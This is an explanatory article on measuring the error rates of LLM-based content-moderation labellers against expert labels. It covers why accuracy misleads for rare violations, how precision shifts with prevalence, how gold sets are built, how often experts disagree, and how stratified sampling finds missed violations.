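# Validating LLM content classifiers against expert labels: sensitivity, false positives and drift

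## What is being checked when an LLM labels content?

Online platforms publish rules about what people may post. For a long time, human reviewers and classifiers (statistical models that learn from many labelled examples) decided whether posts broke those rules. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, are now taking over much of this work. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wants LLMs to do more than 90% of the review work for some content formats by the end of 2026. AI developers also need to check conversations, and the model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists screening an LLM's inputs and outputs among the model's uses.

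LLMs get some of these decisions wrong. The usual way to find out how many is to have trained policy specialists decide the same items and count the disagreements. The specialist's decision, or expert label, serves as the reference answer. Meta, for instance, writes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before the system makes any real ones. Disagreements are easier to count than to interpret, mostly because violations are rare and percentages can be misleading for rare events.

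### From post to label

An LLM that labels content receives the item, the written policy and a prompt with instructions. It returns a label and, usually, a short reason. Engineers at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, describe one such system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Each item is an image, or a few frames of a video, with its title and other text. The policy prompt is roughly 3,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which LLMs process text), compared with 400 for each image. The output is a structured record with a label, a reason of at most 100 tokens and a confidence level.

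The prompt specifies much that the policy leaves open. The prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) requires the model to pick the single category that fits a post best, even if the post breaks several rules. The model may use the catch-all category only as a last resort, and it must write nothing outside a JSON record, a format that other software can read. Anyone who wants error rates for one policy then has to convert these categories into a yes-or-no label for whether a post violates that policy.

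Older classifiers learn a policy from examples, so changing the policy means collecting new examples and retraining. With an LLM, the policy is text that a developer can edit. OpenAI built its gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, to work with any policy a developer supplies, including their own, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. The models put their reasoning in one channel and the final classification in another, which lets staff audit why a decision was made, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. The reasoning can help show how the model interpreted the policy, but error rates depend only on the label.

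OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says the gpt-oss-safeguard models can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. Changing the effort setting or rewording a sentence in the prompt may change which posts the model flags. An error rate therefore applies to a labeller, meaning an LLM together with its prompt and settings, not to the LLM alone.

### Acting on single items and counting totals

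Platforms use the labels for two purposes, enforcement and measurement. In enforcement, the platform acts on individual items based on their labels, for example by removing a post or closing an account. In measurement, it takes no action on individual items, but labels a sample and adds up the flags to estimate prevalence, the share of items (or of views) that truly violate the policy. Pinterest uses its system only for measurement, and Dobi and colleagues state that its labels trigger no action against content or users. Meta uses AI for enforcement and announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has begun using it to measure prevalence too.

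When a classifier's labels are used for enforcement, both false positives and misses affect people. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI moderation has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal is often through more AI. A miss leaves a harmful post up. *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) describes both errors in terms of EU fundamental rights. A wrongful removal interferes with freedom of expression, and missing hate speech fails to protect people from discrimination. Which error is worse depends on the policy. A platform would presumably accept many false alarms to catch threats of violence, but few to catch mild profanity.

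When a labeller is used to count violations, its misses and false alarms offset each other. If it misses 50 violations and wrongly flags 50 harmless posts, the total is right even though 100 labels are wrong. The total is wrong when one kind of error outnumbers the other. This is likely when violations are rare, because the labeller has many more chances to flag a harmless post than to miss a violation. Pinterest's engineers therefore tune their prompts to minimize false alarms while requiring the labeller to still catch a set minimum of violations.

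### Four outcomes, nine measures

Suppose 500 of 100,000 posts (0.5%) break the policy. If anything, this share is high. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* put prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content. Suppose also that the labeller flags 90% of the violating posts and 1% of the harmless ones and, for now, that the expert labels are always right. Each post then falls into one of four cells.

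| | Expert: violating | Expert: not violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeller flags** | 450 true positives (TP) | 995 false positives (FP) | 1,445 |
| **Labeller does not flag** | 50 false negatives (FN) | 98,505 true negatives (TN) | 98,555 |
| **Total** | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

All the common measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
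| Prevalence | Share of items that truly violate | (TP + FN) / all | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of violating items that the labeller flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of non-violating items that the labeller flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Specificity | Share of non-violating items that the labeller leaves alone | TN / (FP + TN) | 99% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that truly violate | TP / (TP + FP) | 31% |
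| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 98.96% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.46 |
| Youden's J (informedness) | Sensitivity minus false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN) | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.46 |

In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the observed agreement, which equals the accuracy of 98.96%. The chance agreement, pₑ, is how often the labeller and expert would agree if each kept their own rate of flagging but picked posts at random. The expert marks 0.5% of posts as violating and the labeller 1.445%, so by chance both would flag about 0.007% of posts and both would pass 98.06%, for a total agreement of 98.07%. Agreement can exceed that by at most 1.93 percentage points, and this labeller exceeds it by 0.89, or 46% of the possible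 improvement.

Kappa stays the same if the labeller and the expert are swapped. It is therefore suited to measuring whether two labellers apply a policy consistently, which is how Pinterest uses it. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) separates this consistency from correctness, which Pinterest scores against expert labels. Labellers who all misread a policy in the same way will agree closely with one another even though their labels are wrong.

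### Why accuracy misleads

A labeller that never flags anything would be right about 99,500 of the 100,000 posts. Its 99.5% accuracy is higher than the 98.96% of the labeller that catches nine violations in ten. Both scores come almost entirely from harmless posts that were correctly left unflagged, because the 500 violations are too few to affect accuracy much. But sensitivity, J and kappa are all zero for the labeller that never flags.

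The same thing happens on real data. Wei and colleagues built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on Civil Comments, an archive of about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which annotators had marked as toxic. The filter found only 33% of the toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%. This also matters in law, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define "accuracy". Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read it as precision and recall. They accept F1 as a summary, but F1 alone doesn't show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

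J does not have accuracy's defect, but it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of false positive rate. In the example, a point of sensitivity is 5 posts and a point of false positive rate is 995. A second labeller with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would have a slightly better J (0.90 against 0.89), but it would raise 3,980 more false alarms to catch 25 more violations.

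A labeller can also flag about the right share of items overall while getting individual items wrong. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had several LLMs rate Civil Comments and set the cut-off so that each flagged 7.5% of them, so by design the totals were close to the human annotators' total. But the labeller that used Anthropic's Haiku model caught only 37% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, with a kappa of 0.31. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 90%, below the 92.5% that flagging nothing would achieve. The reference labels came from annotators rather than policy specialists, so some of the disagreement may be due to noise in the annotators' labels.

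### Why precision changes with prevalence

Precision depends on the labeller and also on how common violations are:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Keep the labeller exactly as it was, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and change only the mix of the 100,000 posts:

| Prevalence | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Kappa |
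|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 98.99% | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 450 | 995 | 31% | 98.96% | 0.46 |
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% | 98.55% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% | 94.50% | 0.89 |

Precision rises from 8% to 99% although the labeller has not changed. Accuracy falls, which is another reason to distrust accuracy as a measure. The last row is plausible because platforms score labellers against a gold set, a fixed and versioned collection of items with expert labels, which often contains a far higher share of violations than live content does. The gold set that Tian and colleagues use for adult content has a good balance of positive and negative examples. A labeller with 99% precision on a set like that could have 31% or 8% precision on the platform.

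Sensitivity and the false positive rate carry over more reliably from the gold set to the platform, because sensitivity is calculated only from violating posts and the false positive rate only from harmless ones, so neither depends on the proportion of violating posts. Applying them to the platform still requires the posts in the gold set to be about as hard to judge as those on the platform.

### One per cent of what?

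The labeller in the example has a false positive rate of 1%, but 69% of its flags are wrong. Both percentages are based on the same 995 wrongly flagged posts. The false positive rate is their share of the 99,500 harmless posts, while the 69% (one minus precision) is their share of the 1,445 flagged posts. A 1% false positive rate therefore does not mean that 99% of flags are correct.

Meta has published both kinds of figure. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, about 1 in 10 removals was a mistake, but the company wrongly removed fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all the items people produced. These figures cover Meta's whole enforcement system, including human reviewers. Both are legitimate measures, but the 1 in 10 is more relevant to someone whose post has just been removed. The number of wrongful removals is also useful, because with hundreds of billions of items in a quarter,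 even a rate well under 0.1% can mean tens of millions of them. Meta defines such a count in *False Positive Volume* (2025).

The terms are easy to misstate. A worked example in Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that at a precision of 98% to 99%, 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 actioned items "were incorrectly identified as violating". Meta meant the opposite, which the same page states further down. Vaguer claims are harder to correct. In November 2026, Meta told the Guardian that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). The 10% is presumably a gain in sensitivity. The 13% could refer to the false positive rate, the share of wrong removals or all errors together, and these need not move in the same direction.

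### What can make a check misleading

Experts disagree and make mistakes when they label content, and a change in how they work can by itself change a published figure. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review workflows.

The sample matters as much as the reference labels. Experts who review only flagged posts can estimate precision but learn nothing about misses, since the 50 missed violations in the example are among the 98,555 posts that the labeller passed. An expert who read those posts at random would find about one miss in every 2,000. A convenience sample may contain posts that are easier or harder to label than the ones users see.

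Even a good sample with good labels goes out of date. Error rates measured in March apply to the labeller and the posts of that month. Since then, the model's provider may have updated it so that it labels identical posts differently (labeller drift), or users may have started posting material that the labeller handles badly (content drift). Tian and colleagues built their framework partly because of "silent quality regressions", in which decisions get worse without anyone noticing. Catching these regressions requires regularly comparing the labeller's decisions with a trustworthy standard.

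## Can expert labels serve as the standard?

In the worked examples so far, we assumed that experts are always right. In practice, how far a platform can rely on their labels depends on who the experts are, how it settles their disagreements and exactly what it asks them.

### Who makes the labels

Tian and colleagues rank Pinterest's sources of labels from most to least trusted. Policy experts, who write the policy and have the final word on what it means, rank highest. Next are the highly trained specialists who label the gold set, followed by team leads, who are experienced reviewers responsible for overseeing the quality of everyday review. Big teams of contracted reviewers, LLMs and older classifiers rank lowest but can handle large volumes.

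Labels from the upper levels are slow and expensive to produce. PPC Land, a marketing trade outlet, describes the usual process in an article on Meta's research. The policy team first labels several hundred representative examples. Expert reviewers then train for about two months before producing several hundred labels a week. Each label may need several rounds of review. Getting from the first examples to several thousand expert labels takes months and raises labelling costs about tenfold.

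A carefully labelled collection can still be unrepresentative. Roblox (2025), a gaming platform, had policy experts label 2,873 examples in 25 subcategories to test its safety model. Its staff created the examples by simulating attacks on the system, and the set contains no user content. A score on such a set measures how well a classifier handles those attacks, but is weak evidence of its error rates on what players write.

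### Votes and adjudication

Asking several people is the simplest way to reduce individual mistakes. Meta may have two people review an item in its prevalence samples, with a third breaking ties. If each reviewer is wrong on 10% of items and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three misunderstand the policy in the same way, the majority is wrong as often as each of them. Real reviewers are between these two extremes, and at Pinterest a three-person majority beat a single reviewer by only a few percentage points on most measures.

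In adjudication, reviewers discuss a disputed item or pass it to someone with more authority, who can also write down a rule for similar cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* describes this process for 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers first labelled 100 posts separately, went through every disagreement and wrote a codebook with rules for cases such as artistic nudity and figurative violent language. They then labelled the full set. Of 1,000 randomly chosen posts, they disagreed on 31, settled 21 of those by discussion and left the other 10 to a third researcher.

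Those 31 disagreements outnumber the unsafe posts, since the researchers finally judged only 27 of the 1,000 posts unsafe. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 across all 4,000 posts, many of which the researchers had picked because they were likely to violate a policy. Kappa must have been lower on the random posts, because 31 disagreements would limit it to about 0.62 even if both researchers had initially flagged all 27 unsafe posts. Like the labeller's kappa in the earlier example, kappa between experts is higher on a set with many violations than on live content.

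LLMs can help decide which items need adjudication. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply moderation rules to images with text, researchers queried two LLMs twice about each case. Experts reviewed every case on which the four answers differed. They also audited 300 of the unanimous cases, in case the models shared an error. The researchers removed cases that stayed ambiguous after expert review. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but the test easier than real moderation, because platforms have to moderate ambiguous posts too.

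### How Pinterest builds its gold set

Pinterest's specialists label and adjudicate the gold set, and the company updates it in a regular cycle that Tian and colleagues describe.

1. **Fix the policy.** A registry stores each version of the policy with its permitted labels. Every decision refers to one version, which nobody can alter afterwards.
2. **Collect candidates.** These come from several streams, including user reports and the samples Pinterest draws to measure prevalence.
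3. **Choose what to label.** A statistical model estimates how likely each candidate is to belong to the existing gold set, judging from an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the image). Candidates with low scores go first because they resemble little that the set already contains.
4. **Label and publish.** Specialists label the chosen items, and Pinterest publishes the enlarged set as a new fixed version.
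5. **Measure.** The system calculates how well the new version covers the platform's content, and scores the LLMs and human reviewers against it. The coverage results guide the next round of selection.

Pinterest measures coverage by sorting images into 256 clusters of similar content and counting how many appear in the gold set. A set with items from 192 clusters would have 75% coverage. The measure shows which clusters are missing entirely, but one item is enough to count a cluster as covered. The clusters also reflect what images look like, so two pictures of the same pill bottle, one captioned as a safety warning and the other as an offer to sell, could fall into the same cluster although only one breaks a policy.

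A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the mix of clusters in the gold set with the mix in live content:

JSD = ½ Σ G log₂(G / M) + ½ Σ L log₂(L / M)

G is a cluster's share of the gold set, L is its share of live content, M is the average of the two, and the sums run over all clusters. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no cluster in common. If there were only two clusters, split 50–50 in the gold set and 90–10 in live content, the result would be about 0.15.

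Pinterest does not try to bring this divergence to zero, because it deliberately includes many rare and difficult items in the set. A larger divergence means the set is less like the platform's content, so applying its scores there calls for more caution.

### How often experts disagree

Tian and colleagues do not report how often Pinterest's specialists disagree. Some of the best figures on expert disagreement come from mental health, where clinicians have rated chatbots' responses. Rating a chatbot's response is a different task from deciding whether a user's message breaks a policy, so these figures are only a rough guide to content labelling.

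In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious distress. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. After correcting for chance, this agreement is weaker if undesirable responses were rare. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if half the responses were undesirable, but 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were.

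In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, using five-point scales and a shared rubric. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed least about ADHD and most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label could do the most damage.

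Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much higher agreement between experts on the same subject. Groups of three clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, for 450 cases in total. All three agreed in 74.7% of cases and split two to one in 25.1%. Any two clinicians therefore agreed about 83% of the time, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. One clinician in each group was a psychologist, whose rating differed from the majority's in only 7 of the 450 cases, so using either one as the reference label would have made little difference.

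The form the clinicians used may explain much of the difference. Bentley and colleagues broke the five judgements into 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about safety. They trained the clinicians beforehand and gave them feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. But the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, and may share habits of judgement that outside experts don't have. The comparison supports asking experts narrow questions, but it can't show how much of the agreement came from the questions rather than the shared workplace.

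In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets under Twitter's hateful conduct policy. The annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful, though they agreed more often on the extreme cases. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, so a platform looking for such posts has few clear positives and many debatable ones.

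### What expert errors do to a labeller's score

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 items violate the policy. The experts miss 10% of the violations and wrongly mark 1% of the clean items. They therefore mark 990 items as violating, of which 900 are real violations and 90 are clean.

A labeller that makes no mistakes would flag all 1,000 real violations, but the experts confirm only 900 of them, so its precision appears to be 90%. It would also seem to miss the 90 clean items that the experts marked as violations, which puts its sensitivity at 900 out of 990, or 91%. Its apparent false positive rate would be 1.1%, because it flags 100 of the 9,010 items that the experts passed.

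A labeller with real errors may look worse or better than this, depending on whether it makes the same errors as the experts:

| Labeller | True sensitivity | True false positive rate | Apparent precision | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| Same error rates as the experts, independent mistakes | 90% | 1% | 82% | 82% | 2.0% |
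| Same mistakes as the experts | 90% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Measured against expert labels, a labeller that copies every expert mistake scores higher than one that makes no mistakes. If a developer repeatedly adjusts a prompt to improve its score on a gold set, the changes may, past a certain point, lead the labeller to reproduce the experts' mistakes.

The problem is worse when violations are rare. At the 0.5% prevalence used earlier, the same experts would mark 1,445 of 100,000 posts as violating, 450 correctly and 995 wrongly. A perfect labeller would agree with them on only those 450, so its apparent sensitivity would be 31%. Most of the shortfall comes from the 995 clean posts, so a second check is most useful on posts that the first expert marked as violating. There are few enough of these to make rechecking practical.

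A Google study, *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), tested the company's PaLM 2 models on 50,000 comments and rechecked some of the reference labels. Google's human raters had judged 10,000 comments to violate each of four policies, on hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation, and another 10,000 to violate none. Two researchers independently relabelled 100 comments from each of the five groups, and a third helped settle disagreements.

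The researchers rejected at most 2% of the "violative" labels in any group. Of the 100 "non-violative" comments, they thought that 8 might violate a policy and that another 15 were impossible to judge without context. One of those 15 urged someone to shoot a horse, which could have been a threat of violence or a remark about a video game. If the 8 comments did violate a policy, even a perfect labeller would flag them, and those flags would be counted as errors. Thomas and colleagues therefore put the maximum measurable precision at 92%.

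That ceiling is only approximate. It is based on eight comments, and the 95% confidence interval for 8 in 100 is about 4% to 15%. The researchers were not trained policy raters, and the original raters had seen the page around each comment. The 8% also counts violations of any of the four policies, while most of the tests concerned one policy at a time. For election misinformation, one version of the prompt reached 99% precision, well above the estimated ceiling.

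Wrongly labelled examples in the prompt can also reduce a classifier's accuracy. Thomas and colleagues gave the larger PaLM 2 model five labelled examples similar to each comment it had to judge. When they reversed the label on one of the five, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.9% for hate speech and from 98.2% to 94.0% for election misinformation.

### Unclear policy or shared misunderstanding?

When reviewers score badly against the gold set, comparing them with each other helps the platform find out why. On a yes-or-no question, two reviewers can disagree only if one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of items, they get the same score against the gold set whether or not their mistakes overlap, but they disagree on none of the items if they make identical mistakes and on 20% if they have no mistake in common.

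Tian and colleagues use this to choose a remedy. Low agreement between reviewers suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training ineffective, so Pinterest reviews both. High agreement combined with many errors suggests that reviewers share a misunderstanding, which is better addressed by retraining them on that point. Suppose a policy bans offering prescription medicine to strangers. If reviewers consistently allow posts that give leftover pills away for free, they probably think the ban covers only sales. If only half of them allow such posts, the policy probably needs clarifying.

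A third possibility is that the gold label is wrong. When careful reviewers agree but contradict the gold set, specialists should look at the item again. Pinterest revises its labels. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues scored labellers only after specialists had adjudicated the gold set a second time.

This kind of diagnosis works better if each label records which rule an item broke. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a sample of Civil Comments. The model caught 92% of the comments that a single combined label marked as unsafe, but only 25% when asked to judge harmful intent alone. A gold set that records only "unsafe" could not have revealed this gap, though its exact size is uncertain because the intent labels came from another LLM's scores and a set of fixed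 rules.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Some researchers object that a single correct label does not always exist. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists in their study and found consistent clinical philosophies behind the conflicting ratings. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third gave more weight to culture. Averaging the ratings may produce a position that none of the experts holds, and adding more psychiatrists would not make the philosophies compatible.

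*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes a related argument about reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves. Attitudes to these words differ even within the group, and the paper treats disagreement between annotators as information about how people understand language. Labels also depend on who the annotators are. The paper cites earlier work in which amateurs marked more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both were trained.

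Forcing raters to choose one answer can also change the result of a validation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) considers what happens if raters may select every answer they find reasonable. Someone who picks "not toxic" when forced to choose might also accept "toxic". The paper compares five LLM judges on Civil Comments under different assumptions about how often this happens. The ranking of the judges changed with the assumption, and forced choices underestimated how common toxicity was. The underestimate depends on counting comments as toxic when enough raters would accept the label. Whether to count them that way is a decision for whoever writes the policy.

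The strongest reply in defence of adjudication is that the people who write a platform's policy can decide what it means, whereas no one has the authority to decide which school of psychiatry is correct. An expert label can then be right or wrong as a reading of the policy, even if people disagree about whether the policy is a good one. Pinterest takes this view. Its specialists typically find that the labeller's false positives are borderline posts rather than plainly harmless ones, but Dobi and colleagues still count them as errors because the statistic is supposed to follow the written policy.

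Adjudication hides how close a decision was, which is a reason to store the individual votes as well. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* notes that developers often reduce disagreement to the single most popular label, and that collecting several ratings per item costs much more. A platform can use the individual votes to check whether its labeller makes errors on items that split the experts or on items where they all agreed, which is more worrying.

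A platform can also put borderline items in their own class, but it then has to decide how to score them. Suppose experts sort 1,000 posts into 100 clear violations, 850 clearly harmless posts and 50 borderline ones. The labeller flags 90 of the violations, 8 of the harmless posts and 25 of the borderline ones.

| Treatment of the 50 borderline posts | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
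| Leave them out | 90% | 0.9% |
| Count them as violating | 77% | 0.9% |
| Count them as not violating | 90% | 3.7% |

Leaving out borderline items gives the best result on both measures, so a report that does this should also state how many it excluded. Borderline items are also useful for improving the policy. When widely seen items repeatedly appear as positives in Pinterest's daily samples, specialists decide whether each one reveals an ambiguity in the policy, a new kind of threat or a labelling error. Pinterest clarifies the policy wording and prompts where it finds ambiguities, and adds labelling errors to the gold set.

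### When the policy changes

A gold label is correct only under one version of the policy. When Pinterest changes a policy, specialists relabel the existing gold set under the new version. Tian and colleagues then compare the two labels for each item and chart how many changed from allowed to violating, how many changed from violating to allowed, and how many did not change. Policy staff can therefore see the effect of the new wording before any reviewer or LLM starts to apply it.

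Some labels may also change only because specialists judge a difficult item differently the second time. Having them relabel a small part of the set under the old policy would show how often that happens. The chart describes only the gold set, which contains many difficult cases, so if 6% of its items move from allowed to violating, the share of live posts affected could be far smaller.

Pinterest then scores all its reviewers and LLMs against the new labels alone. Tian and colleagues consider this sufficient to detect regressions, because a labeller that has become worse at applying the unchanged rules will get a lower overall score. But a labeller can score well overall without adopting the new rules. Suppose 60 of 1,000 labels change from allowed to violating and 10 change the other way. A labeller that kept applying the old policy perfectly would still get 930 items right, or 93%, but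 all 70 changed items wrong. Scoring the changed items separately would reveal this.

Policy changes can also distort published trends. If a platform broadens its definition of harassment in June, measured prevalence will rise in June even if users behave as before. Pinterest stores the policy, prompt and model version with each day's labels, and Dobi and colleagues periodically relabel older samples so that they can compare figures from before and after a change.

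## Which items should experts review?

Even perfect expert labels give misleading error rates if the experts review the wrong items. Platforms already have convenient collections, such as the posts their labeller flagged, the posts users reported and the decisions users appealed, but each leaves out or over-represents some of the errors that a check is meant to find.

### What convenient collections leave out

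Meta estimates its precision by having people label a sample of the content it has already acted on. This sample contains no missed violations, so it can't be used to measure sensitivity. The "proactive rate", the share of removed content that a platform's own systems found before anyone reported it, has the same problem because it leaves out posts that neither the systems nor users caught. Facebook (2021) said this rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech, but added that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

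User reports include some of the items the labeller misses, but not a representative sample of them. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms, and that some users don't report content they were looking for. Someone trying to buy prescription pills has little reason to report the seller. Wei and colleagues add that people can flag content without a concrete reason, or out of malice. At Pinterest, measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

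Appeals exaggerate the share of wrong decisions, because people are more likely to contest a decision they think is wrong. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested. Meta put its precision on Facebook at about 91% in the first half of 2026, which means that about 9% of its actions were wrong. These figures cover different sets of decisions, but both could be true of a single platform. Suppose 900 of 10,000 removals are wrong, and users appeal 30% of the wrong removals but only 7% of the correct ones. The platform then receives 270 justified appeals and 637 unjustified ones. If it reverses only the justified ones, it reverses about 30% of all appeals.

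A change in appeals can still be a useful warning. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses the number of appeals and their success rate to judge whether a spike in Meta's enforcement came from removing more harmless posts. However, users' willingness to appeal may also change, which would make this method less reliable.

Some appeals concern posts that a platform left up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act, accepts such disputes (*Transparency Report*, 2026). According to Courthouse News, the centre overturned 70% of more than 1,400 decisions to leave reported hate speech online. This figure is not a miss rate, because it covers only posts that someone saw, objected to and took to an outside body after the platform refused to remove them.

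Because a gold set contains many difficult items, it is good for comparing labellers but unsuitable for estimating live error rates. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), for example, compared LLM ratings of emotional-support messages with those of two clinically trained annotators. It oversampled messages to include both low and high scores on one uncommon quality, and states that the sample was for assessing agreement, not for estimating how common the quality is.

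### Flagged and unflagged items

To estimate live error rates, experts need to review a validation sample, in which every item had a known chance of selection. The simplest kind gives all items the same chance. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, but it contains few violations. At Facebook's rate for adult nudity, 10,000 random views would include seven or eight violations, and a labeller that misses a tenth of violations would probably miss at most one of them. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company often finds too few examples of the rarest violations for a precise estimate and gives only an upper limit.

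Sampling flagged and unflagged items separately (stratified sampling) makes better use of the experts' time. For example, if a labeller flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 items, experts might review 500 flagged items and 1,000 unflagged ones.

| | Items | Reviewed | Violations found | Items each label stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
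| **Not flagged** | 990,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 990 | 1,980 |

The labeller caught an estimated 8,000 of 9,980 violations, a sensitivity of 80%. Its precision is also 80%, and its false positive rate is about 0.2%. These estimates depend on the fifth column. Simply pooling the 1,500 labels would give a sensitivity of 99.5% (400 of 402 violations) and a false positive rate of 9%.

Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each label by the number of items it stands for. An unflagged item had a 1 in 990 chance of selection, so its label counts 990 times.

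The 80% sensitivity estimate is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on two violations that the experts found among the unflagged items. If they had found one, the estimate would be 89%, and if they had found three, it would be 73%. Even if the labeller missed exactly 1,980 violations, about one in seven samples of this size would contain none of them, and the labeller would appear to catch everything.

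Wei and colleagues convert the uncertainty about misses into a range for sensitivity. Two misses in a sample of 1,000 unflagged items give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.024% to 0.72% for the rate of misses among unflagged items. That is 240 to 7,130 misses among all 990,000. Sensitivity is the 8,000 correctly flagged items divided by the sum of those items and the misses, which gives an interval of 53% to 97%.

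This calculation treats the 8,000 as exact, although it is also an estimate. When that uncertainty matters, Wei and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. A bootstrap would change little here, because the uncertainty in the 400 confirmed flags changes sensitivity by less than one percentage point.

Sampling flagged and unflagged items separately therefore improves the precision estimate much more than the sensitivity estimate. A uniform sample of 1,500 items would contain about 15 flagged items, so its range for precision would be roughly 52% to 96%, compared with 76% to 83% for the two-stratum sample. The range for sensitivity would be about the same in both. To narrow it, experts have to find more of the items the classifier missed.

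### Looking where misses are likely

A risk score from another classifier can help experts find misses. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring items among the 990,000 unflagged ones contain 1,500 of the 1,980 misses. The platform can then review a larger share of the high-scoring items and give each of them a smaller weight in the estimate. The table compares different splits of the 1,000 labels. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated number of misses and the true number.

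| High-scoring items reviewed | Other items reviewed | Misses found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from all 990,000 | | 2 | 1,400 |
| 290 | 710 | 9 | 940 |
| 700 | 300 | 21 | 1,270 |
| 900 | 100 | 27 | 2,140 |

The 290–710 split is close to the best possible, and random sampling would need about 2,200 labels to match it. The last split finds three times as many misses but gives a worse estimate than random sampling. Each of its 100 labels in the low-scoring group represents 9,400 items, so finding a single miss there would add 9,400 to the estimated total.

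The score should come from a system whose mistakes differ from the labeller's. The labeller's own confidence may be a poor guide, because it could be high when the labeller wrongly marks a post as harmless. A poor score wastes labels, but as Wei and colleagues note, it can't bias the estimate. The experts still decide every label, and the weights correct for how often each kind of item was chosen.

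Nobody knows beforehand how many misses each group contains, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample in each group and use the results to divide the remaining labels among the groups. In their tests on Civil Comments, the best choices saved up to half the labels that random sampling needed. On six Reddit forums the saving was 15% to 42%, even though the classifier that formed the groups had been trained on a different forum.

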